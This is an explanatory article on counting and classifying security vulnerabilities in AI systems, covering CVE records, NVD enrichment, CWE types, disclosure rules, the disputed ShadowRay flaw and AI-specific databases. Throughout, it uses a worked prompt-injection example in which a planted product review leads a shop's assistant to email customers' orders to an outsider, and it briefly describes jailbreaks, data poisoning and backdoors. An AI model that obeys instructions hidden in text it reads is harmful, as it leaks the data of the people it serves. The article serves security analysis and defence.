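# Vulnerability trend analysis for AI systems

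## What is vulnerability trend analysis, and what does it count?

Vulnerability trend analysis is a computer security practice in which analysts collect reports of security flaws, describe them in a common form, and count them over time to anticipate attacks and decide what to protect first. For ordinary software, analysts can use shared public records that began to develop in 1999. For AI systems, the practice is newer and less settled, partly because these systems can fail in ways that no programmer wrote into their code.

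An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system's model, data, software or hardware that an attacker can use to break a security property. Security specialists usually name three such properties: confidentiality (only authorised people see the information), integrity (the information and the system stay accurate and complete) and availability (authorised users can reach the system when they need it).

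### From weakness to incident

Suppose a furniture shop puts an assistant on its website. The shop bought the assistant from a software vendor that also sells it to other shops. When a customer types a question, the assistant looks up help pages, product reviews and the customer's past orders. It sends the question, this material and the shop's own instructions to a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, which writes the reply. The assistant can also send emails on the shop's behalf.

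In this design, the model receives the shop's instructions and strangers' reviews as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, which is a weakness. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) applies established cybersecurity terms to AI and defines a weakness as a type of bug or fault that somebody could exploit, without tying it to a particular product. A vulnerability occurs in a particular product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a product has a vulnerability if somebody can exploit at least one weakness in it and thereby harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the shop's case, the vulnerability is in version 2.1 of the vendor's assistant, which reads reviews that anybody may post and can email a customer's order history to any address without a human check.

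An exploit is the means of using the vulnerability, here a review containing a sentence that tells the assistant to forward the customer's orders to an outside address. Somebody who posts that review on the shop's site carries out an attack. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text that it should only read. If a customer then asks about the sofa and the assistant forwards her order history, the shop has had an incident. Bieringer and colleagues use a definition of incident that also includes events that only potentially endanger a system, so an email that a filter stopped might count too.

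Each of these terms gives a different count. One weakness can underlie vulnerabilities in dozens of products, one vulnerability can have many exploits, and many vulnerabilities are never exploited. The number of recorded vulnerabilities can therefore rise in a year when incidents fall. As Bieringer and colleagues point out, general reporting of AI incidents centres on harm and does not require an attacker. If the assistant had invented a delivery date and a customer had lost a day's pay waiting at home, a general incident database might list the case even though no vulnerability was involved.

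### The layers of an AI system

The flaw in the shop's assistant is in the part of the program that gathers text for the model. Flaws also occur in the layers below and above that part. *Harnessing AI's Potential*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, divides an AI system into infrastructure, model and applications. A finer division is more useful for counting, because the repair and the person who has to make it differ from layer to layer.

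The lowest layer consists of the graphics processors that do the model's arithmetic and their drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control them. If the shop rents a processor that other firms also use, a flaw that lets one tenant read another's memory exposes customers' conversations, no matter how careful the assistant's vendor has been. The layer above the hardware consists of machine-learning frameworks, which are libraries such as TensorFlow that developers use to build and run models. Frameworks contain ordinary programming errors, which a new version can usually correct.

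A model is distributed as a file of weights, the numbers set by training. Some file formats can also hold instructions. A file in pickle, Python's format for saving objects, can contain instructions that the computer runs while loading the file, so a tampered model can take over the machine before the model answers any questions. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA, which makes both processors and AI software, attributes the problem to the format and the framework, and notes that converting the model to a safe format removes the risk.

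An attacker can also interfere earlier, by slipping chosen examples into a model's training data. This is called poisoning, and it can, for instance, plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND study by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), rates training data as carrying the greatest overall risk of the components it examined. The rating doesn't measure how often attackers actually poison data.

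A finished model's behaviour can also make it vulnerable, even when the code contains no mistakes. Small changes to an image can make a vision model misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and a cleverly worded request, or jailbreak, can bypass a language model's restrictions. Repeated queries can extract fragments of the training data or let a competitor copy the model.

The two remaining layers belong to the application around the model. The first, retrieval and prompts, covers everything the program gives the model: the shop's instructions, the customer's question, and the reviews and help pages it fetches to inform the answer (retrieval-augmented generation). The second, agents and their tools, applies when the model can act as well as write. An agent is a program in which a model chooses the next step and carries it out through tools, such as the assistant's email function. Developers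 often connect tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to a language model through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server can have flaws of its own, such as passing the model's output to a command line unchecked, and it also increases the damage that flaws elsewhere can do. Without the email function, the planted review could have led the assistant to give a strange answer, but not to email anyone's orders.

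The layers also differ in how easily their flaws can be counted. An error in a framework has a first faulty version and, once repaired, a last one. Alhajjar and colleagues distinguish 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI, most of them unlike traditional software flaws, and find that many can be only partly patched and can persist from one model version to the next. It is hard to say when such a flaw begins or ends, or whether the same flaw in ten models counts as one vulnerability or ten. Specialists also disagree about which model weaknesses belong in the public register.

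### The public databases and scores

Most counts start from that register, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. A CVE record describes one publicly disclosed vulnerability under a unique identifier, so a vendor and its customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program is a voluntary international effort. MITRE, a US non-profit, acts as its secretariat, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, backs it. People use "a CVE" to mean either the identifier or the record, and the CVE Program marks the abbreviation alone as ambiguous in its glossary.

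A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that the CVE programme has authorised to assign identifiers and publish records within an agreed scope, often its own products. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported more than 530 CNAs in August 2026. If a supplier has no CNA, MITRE can assign the identifier as a CNA of last resort.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, takes in the CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST used to aim to analyse every record, but NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would prioritise those that meet certain criteria. The others still appear in the database but may lack the added details.

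The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw, whereas the CVE list records specific flaws in specific products. For example, if the vendor had written the email service's password into the assistant's source code, the type would be CWE-798, use of hard-coded credentials. MITRE's *New to CWE* uses this type as its worked example. CISA sponsors the CWE, and a MITRE-operated institute manages it.

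Two scores accompany many records. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard, and CNAs, NIST or other analysts assign the scores. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. A company called Empirical Security generates the EPSS scores and FIRST publishes them, according to the company's *EPSS Models*. Each EPSS score comes with a percentile. In an example from GitHub (2024), a vulnerability has a 90.534% chance of exploitation and is at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of the others are less likely to be exploited.

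The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws for which there is evidence of active exploitation. CISA set it up in 2021, together with a directive that required US federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). In June 2026, CISA (2026) updated these duties with a new directive that lets agencies defer lower-risk repairs.

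Most of these services were developed for ordinary software. Collections specific to AI include MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of case studies and techniques for attacking AI systems, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open collection of documented failures of AI systems.

### AI vulnerabilities and AI-found vulnerabilities

An AI-found vulnerability is a weakness in any software that somebody discovered with the help of an AI tool. The term describes how people found the flaw, whereas "AI vulnerability" describes where the flaw is. If a language model finds an error in a printer driver's source code, the flaw is AI-found but not an AI vulnerability. The hole in the furniture shop's assistant is an AI vulnerability even if a customer stumbles on it without using AI. A flaw in TensorFlow that a model discovers is both.

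Headlines blur the difference between vulnerabilities in AI systems and vulnerabilities found by AI. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) is about the large number of vulnerability reports, some of them wrong, that developers of all kinds of commercial and open-source software now receive, although its title suggests an article about flaws in AI. The two are also easy to confuse because a company that sells language models has flaws in its own products to disclose, while its models also find flaws in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* concerns AI companies as finders of vulnerabilities, since they may discover them faster than existing procedures can handle.

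When asked in detail, practitioners distinguish between vulnerability discovery using AI and the risks of adopting AI. Most comments from participants at a July 2026 forum on AI-enabled discovery were about the volume and quality of reports, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). The notes list the risks of adopting AI under a separate heading, including prompt attacks, data leakage and immature AI libraries.

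The confusion distorts trend analysis. Vulnerabilities that AI finds in browsers and printers raise the total number of CVE records, so anyone who uses that total to measure AI security will see a decline that has not occurred. Counts for AI software itself are also affected, because researchers with better tools find more vulnerabilities in machine-learning frameworks even if the code is no worse than before.

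### The working cycle

Vulnerability trend analysis starts with findings. A finding is any report of a weakness, whether or not it has entered a public database. The analysis turns findings into decisions in six steps.

| Step | What the analysts do | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gather findings from CVE records, vendors' notices, research papers and reports of attacks | A pool of findings without duplicates |
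| Classify | Note the type of weakness, the layer and the product for each finding | Findings in comparable groups |
| Score | Add severity, the likelihood of exploitation and any evidence of attacks | Groups in which the urgent cases stand out |
| Count | Tally each group by month or quarter under fixed rules | A series of numbers over time |
| Forecast | Extend the series, with a margin of error, and look for signs of new kinds of attack | Expected volumes and likely targets |
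| Act | Repair, restrict or monitor systems, and assign staff and money | Changed systems, in which people make new findings |

A mistake early in the cycle carries through to the end. If a researcher reports the hole in the shop's assistant and the vendor, as a CNA, publishes a record with a vague weakness type such as "improper input validation", an analyst who counts prompt injections will miss the finding, and the forecast will be too low. The scoring step is necessary because, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said at the July forum, a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but an organisation needs other information to decide whether to deal with it first.

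The last step affects the first. After the vendor adds a human check on outgoing emails, attackers may turn to another tool. Researchers who have read about the case will also test similar assistants and report more findings, so part of any later rise in the count will come from this extra testing.

Several groups divide the cycle between them. Vendors receive reports about their own products, and many publish the records as CNAs. National agencies such as NIST and CISA enrich the records and list the flaws that attackers are using. Researchers at universities, institutes and security companies look for flaws, develop classifications and build the forecasting models. Companies that run AI systems, like the furniture shop, take most of the action, and only they know which version they have installed and what their assistant has permission to do. The audience at the July forum gives some idea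 of the mix, with 31% mainly evaluating reports, assigning identifiers or coordinating disclosure, 17% managing vulnerabilities inside an organisation, and another 17% working on policy, governance, risk or research.

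## Where do findings come from, and which of them get a record?

Suppose a security researcher, rather than an attacker, notices the hole in the furniture shop's assistant and confirms it with a test account. An analyst can count her finding among the CVE records only after somebody accepts it as a vulnerability, gives it an identifier and publishes a description. The process can fail at any of these steps.

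### From discovery to a record

Some findings are never made public. An attacker has no reason to tell anyone, and a vendor's own engineers may fix a flaw in the next release without mentioning it. OpenAI (2025), a CNA, limits its CVE policy to flaws found outside its standard internal security processes. Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs should disclose flaws that could do significant harm or that require other people to act, and may decide whether to disclose the rest. The rules also discourage assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the shop had written the assistant for its own use, the flaw would probably have had no CVE record, no matter how many customers it exposed.

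The researcher must then find the right recipient. The shop runs the assistant, the vendor wrote it, and a third company may have trained the model inside it. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues cite research in which staff tended to assume that security was another team's job. They expect AI to make this worse, because it is hard to establish whether the data, the model or the surrounding code is at fault. Even a report that reaches the right recipient may have to wait. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Stig Palmquist described open-source maintainers who receive duplicates, false alarms and machine-written reports whose length makes genuine findings harder to assess. Daniel Larson of CISA added that overloaded suppliers may struggle to check findings before the disclosure deadline.

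The supplier's answer matters because the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope best fits the product, often the supplier itself, gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

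A researcher who follows good practice and keeps the flaw secret is in a weaker position. If the supplier decides that no vulnerability exists, she has to open a formal dispute. She could publish instead, and the 72-hour rule would apply, but attackers would learn of the flaw before anyone had fixed it.

Another gap in the records arises because customers never install many AI products. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. It also leaves out misconfigurations and issues it considers unimportant. If the assistant's vendor followed the same policy and ran the assistant on its own machines, it could fix the flaw overnight and leave no record. One practical argument for this is that the shop would have nothing to install. The CVE Program forbids CNAs to base their decision solely on the fact that a product runs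 in the cloud or uses AI, but a supplier can often give another reason for refusing. CVE counts therefore overrepresent AI software that people download and underrepresent the hosted services through which much of the public uses AI.

Once a supplier accepts the finding, it reserves an identifier, which stays private until disclosure. Each flaw that somebody could fix independently gets its own identifier, but a CNA that cannot tell should assign only one. After disclosing the flaw, the CNA should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and give the type or cause of the flaw.

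A prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code, went through every step. A researcher reported it through the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports. The resulting record, CVE-2024-3303, is on the website of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The record includes a weakness type written for language models, CWE-1427, and exact version ranges, so an administrator running version 17.7 can see that the flaw is present in releases before 17.7.4.

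A CNA can reject its own record after publishing it, for example because it duplicates another or because no vulnerability existed. Copies may remain after the rejection. *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs*, from the open-source language model interface Open WebUI, warns about AI-written summaries that remain available after a record is rejected and still advise readers to upgrade. Analysts can avoid counting rejected records by filtering on the field that gives each record's current state.

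### Records without details

A new record often has little detail, and for years users relied on the NVD to add more. In April 2026, after a long struggle to keep up with submissions, NIST decided to analyse only some records. According to NIST, submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth of NIST telling a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

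NIST now prioritizes flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact, citing a definition of critical software. It has always prioritized flaws in the KEV catalogue. It labels the rest "lowest priority" and sets no date for enriching them. If a CNA has supplied a severity score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own. It also cleared the backlog that had built up since early 2024 by moving unenriched records with an NVD publication date before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, which it will do as resources allow.

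This applies to software in general, but it is likely to affect AI libraries. An operating system on millions of computers has a strong claim to priority, while a small library that passes documents to a language model, or an MCP server with one volunteer maintainer, may have none until attackers have exploited it.

Losing product lists may do more harm than losing scores. Many scanners compare the programs on a computer with the machine-readable product names in the NVD, so without those names a scanner can have a record of a vulnerability and still fail to match it to an installed library. Coverage of AI tools is already patchy. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by the security company Expel, lists vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude products and reports that scanning technology covers 44% of them. Missing product data is only one possible reason for this gap.

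NIST's decision also creates a break in the data. An analyst who uses the NVD's product names to identify AI libraries will probably find fewer of them from April 2026, regardless of what has happened to the libraries. The undercount also affects 2024 and 2025, because the abandoned backlog dates from those years, when developers were building many tools around language models. Counts are more consistent over time when they use product names from the CNA's own part of the record or package names from an open-source database.

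### Should a model have CVE records?

The flaw in the shop's assistant is in an application with a vendor and a version number. It is much less clear how a weakness in the model itself gets a record.

NVIDIA argues that CVE records belong to frameworks and applications. It sorts most of the flaws proposed for model CVEs into three kinds: faults in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. It then asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. In almost all cases, NVIDIA answers no to both. Every model open to unrestricted queries faces the same kinds of attack, so a separate record for each would only repeat a known fact about machine learning.

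NVIDIA supports this with a comparison to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the commands on. The comparison holds only in part, because a programmer can send the database its commands and the user's text separately, and the database will keep them apart. A language model can't keep them apart this way, so the programmer has no equally dependable fix and has to limit the damage instead, for instance by having a person approve each email.

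Under the CVE rules too, when a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functionality, the CNA has to ask whether that functionality can be used securely. If it can, each application known to use it insecurely needs its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate ones. Suppose that a human check on outgoing email counts as a secure way to use a language model. The flaw in the shop's assistant then gets a record, and so does the same flaw in a rival's product. If the check does not count, one record could cover every application in which a model reads strangers' text, which would be of little use in deciding what to repair. On this reading, the rules lead to much the same result as NVIDIA's argument about prompt injection, without excluding models on principle.

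Most jailbreaks fall under a different rule. CNAs should not treat a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Filters and safety training fit this description well because they stop many harmful requests but miss others. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through dedicated channels.

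Not all of the rules support NVIDIA's position, however. A CNA that cannot clearly decide after an honest effort should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the issue under one name. NVIDIA worries that such identifiers add noise. It does accept that a model with a deliberately planted backdoor may warrant a CVE record, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track. The rules also allow CNAs to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

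The CVE programme has had a working group on these questions since August 2024, according to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, an article from the security company Zafran. The group asked its members which cases deserved identifiers, and in January the CVE Program (2025) called the answers "surprisingly mixed". Keller describes an early proposal that sorts prompt injections by what they achieve. One that only gets past a filter would generally get no identifier, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could, so the case of the shop's assistant would qualify.

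By the following autumn, the group had a draft playbook for companies that release AI products. It told the board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). This is a weaker claim than NVIDIA's because it only describes where problems occur. The rules that took effect in August 2026 still have no chapter on AI, so each CNA has to apply the general ones, and analysts must pick out the AI cases afterwards. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, did so for 2021 to 2025 with a set of AI agents that sorted records into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI.

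Bieringer and colleagues agree with NVIDIA that the weaknesses of models are general and well known, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that if virtually every model has potential vulnerabilities, people learn little from a register of them, and reports should show which ones attackers exploit and how. They consider it hopeless to adapt the existing procedures and want an independent body to oversee reporting on AI security. This is too pessimistic for frameworks and applications, as the GitLab record shows, and they themselves cite a TensorFlow flaw with a CVE identifier as relevant to AI. Their case is much stronger for models, where four practical difficulties make it hard to create a useful record.

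One problem is that a flaw may have no fix. It can still get a record, because CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. But the software that companies use to manage updates looks for a version without the flaw, and retraining a model may make an attack rarer without ending it. Keller advises organisations to keep their own registers of such weaknesses and to restrict what a model's tools may do instead of waiting for a patch.

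The attack may also work only some of the time. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), who examine disclosure for machine learning, point out that a flaw in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Suppose the planted review succeeds in 15% of attempts. A vendor who tries it twice has a 72% chance of seeing it fail both times, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. Even with twenty attempts, the chance that all of them fail is about 4%. A useful report therefore needs the text of the attack, the number of trials and the success rate, and somebody has to decide how high a rate counts as a vulnerability.

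A researcher with an automated tool can produce thousands of wordings that get round the same restriction. These look like one flaw if one round of retraining would stop most of them, but like thousands if the developer has to block each with its own filter. Under the rule that uncertain cases share an identifier, they should get one identifier between them, though the rule on imperfect detection may mean they get none. Bieringer and colleagues suggest "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that developers can prepare for a whole batch at once. That suits the problem better than single records, but the number of prompts in a dataset is not a count of the model's vulnerabilities.

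The remaining obstacle is that companies tend to withhold their models and training data, whereas outsiders can often inspect the faulty part of an ordinary program. Bieringer and colleagues propose that the reporter identify the underlying cause and demonstrate it on a public model. For example, if a certain string of text makes a private model repeat its training data, the reporter would show the same effect on a public one. Other developers could then test their own models. But the cause may be hard or even impossible to establish, as Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge.

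### ShadowRay, a disputed flaw

A CVE record does not guarantee that defenders will see a flaw. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs, including AI workloads, over many computers. Its developer, Anyscale, counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users, according to The Record, a security news site. Users submit jobs through an interface that, in the versions at issue, had no built-in check on who was submitting them. This is convenient on a private network, but if the interface is exposed to the open internet, a stranger can run programs on the whole group of machines.

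The security company Bishop Fox reported this and other flaws to Anyscale in August 2023. Anyscale considered the reports irrelevant because Ray was not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network, according to Bishop Fox consultant Berenice Flores Garcia in Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. MITRE assigned the identifier CVE-2023-48022, and the record appeared on 28 November. Two days later, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) announced fixes for four of the five reported flaws and called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The company left the job interface open, calling the lack of authentication "a long-standing design decision", as quoted in TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*.

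The record is therefore marked "disputed", and its description includes the vendor's objection. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) present the case as an example from MITRE ATLAS in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*. They say that security scans left the flaw out because of the dispute. Over seven months, attackers used the interface to steal sensitive information and to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks and named them ShadowRay, found thousands of compromised servers. Colter and colleagues give an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time, without a breakdown.

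It is hard to say how much of this the dispute caused. A scanner could have warned administrators that their machines were exposed, but it could not have provided a patch, and the victims had connected Ray to the internet against Anyscale's advice. The current CVE rules, which do not apply to old decisions, support both sides. Under them, CNAs should treat default settings that allow direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but they may exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Anyscale had documented its assumption about private networks, but the thousands of exposed servers suggest that many administrators either did not know of it or did not act on it.

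In early November 2025, Oligo's researchers found a new campaign against the same flaw. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes it as turning clusters of AI machines into a self-spreading botnet. Users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can choose to require an access token, but OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, still marked the flaw's entry as disputed in August 2026 (OSV, *CVE-2023-48022*, 2023). OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a third-party copy of the data, lists an EPSS score of 92.2% for the flaw but no entry in the KEV catalogue. If that copy is accurate, an analyst who treated the KEV catalogue as a complete list of exploited flaws would miss one that attackers have used in two known campaigns.

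The CVE Board discussed permanently disputed records in October 2025 without settling the matter. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision. Others thought it would serve users better to show both positions in the record and let them judge by their own circumstances. A CVE Program pilot for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software may lead to fewer disputed records. Participants are not to assign an identifier if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little practical relevance. Read strictly, this rule would have kept ShadowRay off the CVE list, since Anyscale did not support Ray on open networks. For trend analysis, it is safer to keep disputed records in the data and report them separately.

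### Collections outside the CVE list

Analysts can recover part of what the CVE list misses from other collections. Suppliers' own advisories are the most similar to CVE records. Open-source projects often publish theirs on GitHub, as Anthropic does for Claude Code, its programming agent. An advisory can cover a flaw that has no CVE record, but this depends on the maintainer's willingness to call something a flaw. Advisories also create duplicates. OSV links ShadowRay's CVE number to a GitHub advisory and to a Python package advisory, PYSEC-2026-517, which has a 2026 number although the flaw became public in 2023.

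Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections devoted to AI as they stood in June 2025. Five of them show how differently the collections are put together.

| Collection | Entries, June 2025 | Where the entries come from | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 4,500 | News media and research papers | Attacks that nobody made public |
| huntr, a bug bounty platform | Over 1,500 | Researchers' submissions | Weaknesses of models themselves |
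| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | News media and research papers | The technical flaw behind the harm |
| AVID | 53 | Research papers and news media | Most flaws in AI software that already had a CVE record |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Research papers and news media | Routine or repeated attacks |

The totals are not comparable because an entry may be a newspaper story about a chatbot or a flaw with working attack code. Only three of the nine collections, including huntr, contained cases that a reader could reproduce. Researchers submit findings directly to huntr, and some of these later receive CVE identifiers. Bieringer and colleagues classify huntr's entries as general security rather than AI security, so a large number of bounty reports can contain almost no information about attacks on models. Bounties also draw researchers to whatever sponsors pay for.

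Incident databases record cases where somebody was harmed, so they omit flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. The OECD's common format for reporting incidents has 29 fields, on matters such as who was harmed and how, but Bieringer and colleagues found none about the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. If the shop's customers complained to a newspaper about their leaked orders, the case might enter such a database quickly, but an analyst could not tell from the entry whether the cause was prompt injection, a stolen password or an employee's mistake.

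Companies that have been attacked often prefer not to be named, and MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing initiative for them in September 2024. Colter and colleagues compare it with MITRE's systems for handling CVE records and aviation safety data. Trusted contributors submit incidents and receive anonymised accounts of other members' cases. This can bring in attacks that never reach the press, but the public cannot count incidents shared only among members. The public can see the ATLAS case studies, but these were selected to illustrate techniques. Some describe attacks by real criminals and others describe realistic exercises by red teams, testers who play the part of the attacker, so the number of case studies is not a count of attacks.

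Red-team tests are another source of findings, and the best one for weaknesses of models. A tool such as garak sends a model many hostile prompts and records which ones succeed, and readers can repeat the test. The results show what a model can be made to do under the test conditions, but not whether an attacker has tried the same thing or whether an application around the model would have stopped it. Testers also choose which models to examine, so a popular open model may accumulate failures because everyone can download it.

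AVID combines several of these sources. It defines AI vulnerability more broadly than security specialists do. According to AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the term includes unintentional failures such as demographic bias in a dataset. AVID also claims to hold details that allow readers to reproduce a failure in a specific model, but Bieringer and colleagues did not list its cases as reproducible.

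In 2026 AVID's maintainers rebuilt the database around general-purpose AI, meaning large generative models and the tools, applications and agents built on them. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar reports 277 additions. Some are existing CVE records for AI software, including a set for the agent program OpenClaw. Others come from garak, the evaluation framework Inspect AI and jailbreak scans by 0DIN, and a few come from companies that reported failures themselves. Older entries remain, with a note that the maintainers selected them under a wider scope.

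The rebuild makes AVID more useful for finding cases but less suitable for counting them. Anyone who adds its total to the CVE total will count many flaws twice. The growth from 53 entries to several hundred reflects new imports and new scope, and a tool that now drafts a report from a single web address will make further entries easier to add. Majumdar says AVID will for now accept new submissions only as "reports" and add no new "vulnerabilities", because the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. AVID also no longer requires its own classification for every entry and supports several classifications side by side.

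When a flaw is on a laboratory's own servers, the laboratory's incident report may be the only public record of it. The report can include details no outsider could supply, such as logs, the order of events and the safeguards that failed. The laboratory also decides whether to publish, when, and how much to include. Two laboratories with the same number of incidents can therefore have very different public records, and the one that publishes more may appear less secure.

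## How is a finding classified?

CVE records, bounty reports and laboratories' own incident reports describe flaws in different words and at very different lengths. To count these findings together, an analyst has to put them into a common form and group similar ones. Several published schemes do this, but they group findings by different criteria, such as the programmer's mistake or the attacker's method. The choice of scheme therefore affects which trends an analyst can see.

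### What a record should contain

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes fields for AI vulnerability records, including an identifier, the model and its version, the weakness type, severity, affected products and mitigation. This is roughly a CVE record with the model added. It is enough for looking up one flaw, but comparing thousands of flaws over several years requires more information. The following table gives the useful attributes, apart from severity, for the flaw in the furniture shop's assistant. The dates and test results are invented.

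| Attribute | Entry for the shop's assistant | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Component and version | Code that gathers text for the model, version 2.1 | Which installations have the flaw |
| Lifecycle stage | Deployment | Whether the cause lies in the data, the training or the running system |
| Weakness type | Strangers' text enters the prompt without separation | Which other flaws have the same cause |
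| Attack technique | Prompt injection through a product review | Which defences to test |
| Access the attacker needs | Permission to post a review | How many people could try it |
| Effect | Disclosure of customers' orders | Who suffers and how |
| Reproducibility | 3 successes in 20 attempts, with the text of the review | Whether a later repair has made a difference |
| Possibility of a patch | Partial: a human check on outgoing email | Whether to wait for an update or restrict the system |
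| Dates | Discovered 10 March, reported 12 March, fixed 2 April, published 6 May | How long each step took |

A classification needs to describe the attacker's access in more detail for AI systems than for most software. An attacker may be able to read a model's weights, add examples to its training data, send it queries, or only leave text that the model will later process. Two records may both describe model theft, but one attacker sent millions of queries through a public interface and the other had a password to the storage server. An analyst who ignores access would group these attacks together, even though the defences against them have almost nothing in common.

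The choice of date determines the period in which a finding counts. The shop's flaw belongs to the first quarter by discovery and to the second by publication. Publication dates are easier to use because every public record has one, but they partly measure how quickly suppliers disclose flaws. A discovery date shows only when someone willing to report the flaw found it, and an attacker may have known about it for months by then. It is best to keep all four dates and use the same one throughout a series.

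An empty "patch" field can mean that no patch exists or that nobody looked for one. An analyst who treats both cases as "no patch" will overestimate how hard AI flaws are to repair, so "unknown" should have its own code. A record should also list the finding's identifiers in other collections, which is the simplest way to avoid counting it twice. Only four of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared link to CVE records or the NVD.

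### Flaw, attack, harm and component

The CWE is the natural starting point because CVE records already use it. It groups findings by the underlying mistake and has more than 900 entries. The first additions for AI came in the July 2024 release, according to Cisco, whose subsidiary Robust Intelligence helps lead the CWE's AI working group. A new entry, CWE-1426, covers programs that fail to validate what a generative model produces. MITRE also revised CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that cannot handle deliberately altered inputs, such as a stop sign altered so that a vision model mistakes it for a speed-limit sign. CWE-1427, the type in the GitLab record, was added later and covers text that enters a model's prompt without proper treatment.

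CWE-1427 covers improper handling of a model's input, and CWE-1426 covers improper handling of its output. The shop's assistant has both weaknesses because it reads reviews without separating them from its instructions, then sends whatever email the model's output specifies. A record may list both types, so a count of weakness types can exceed the number of flaws, and the analyst has to say which count a chart shows.

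Many flaws in AI software have no AI-specific type. In the same release, MITRE added an AI example to the entry for command injection (CWE-77) and real AI cases to the entries for SQL injection, path traversal and code injection. An MCP server that passes a model's output to a command line unchecked thus has the same type of flaw as a home router whose settings page does this with user input. A search of the CVE list for only the new AI types will miss most of the flaws in machine-learning frameworks. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* proposes a catalogue of AI weaknesses separate from the CWE, with entries such as AI-CWE-100 for inadequate input filtering. This could describe AI flaws more precisely, but the MCP server's flaw could then fit a type in each catalogue.

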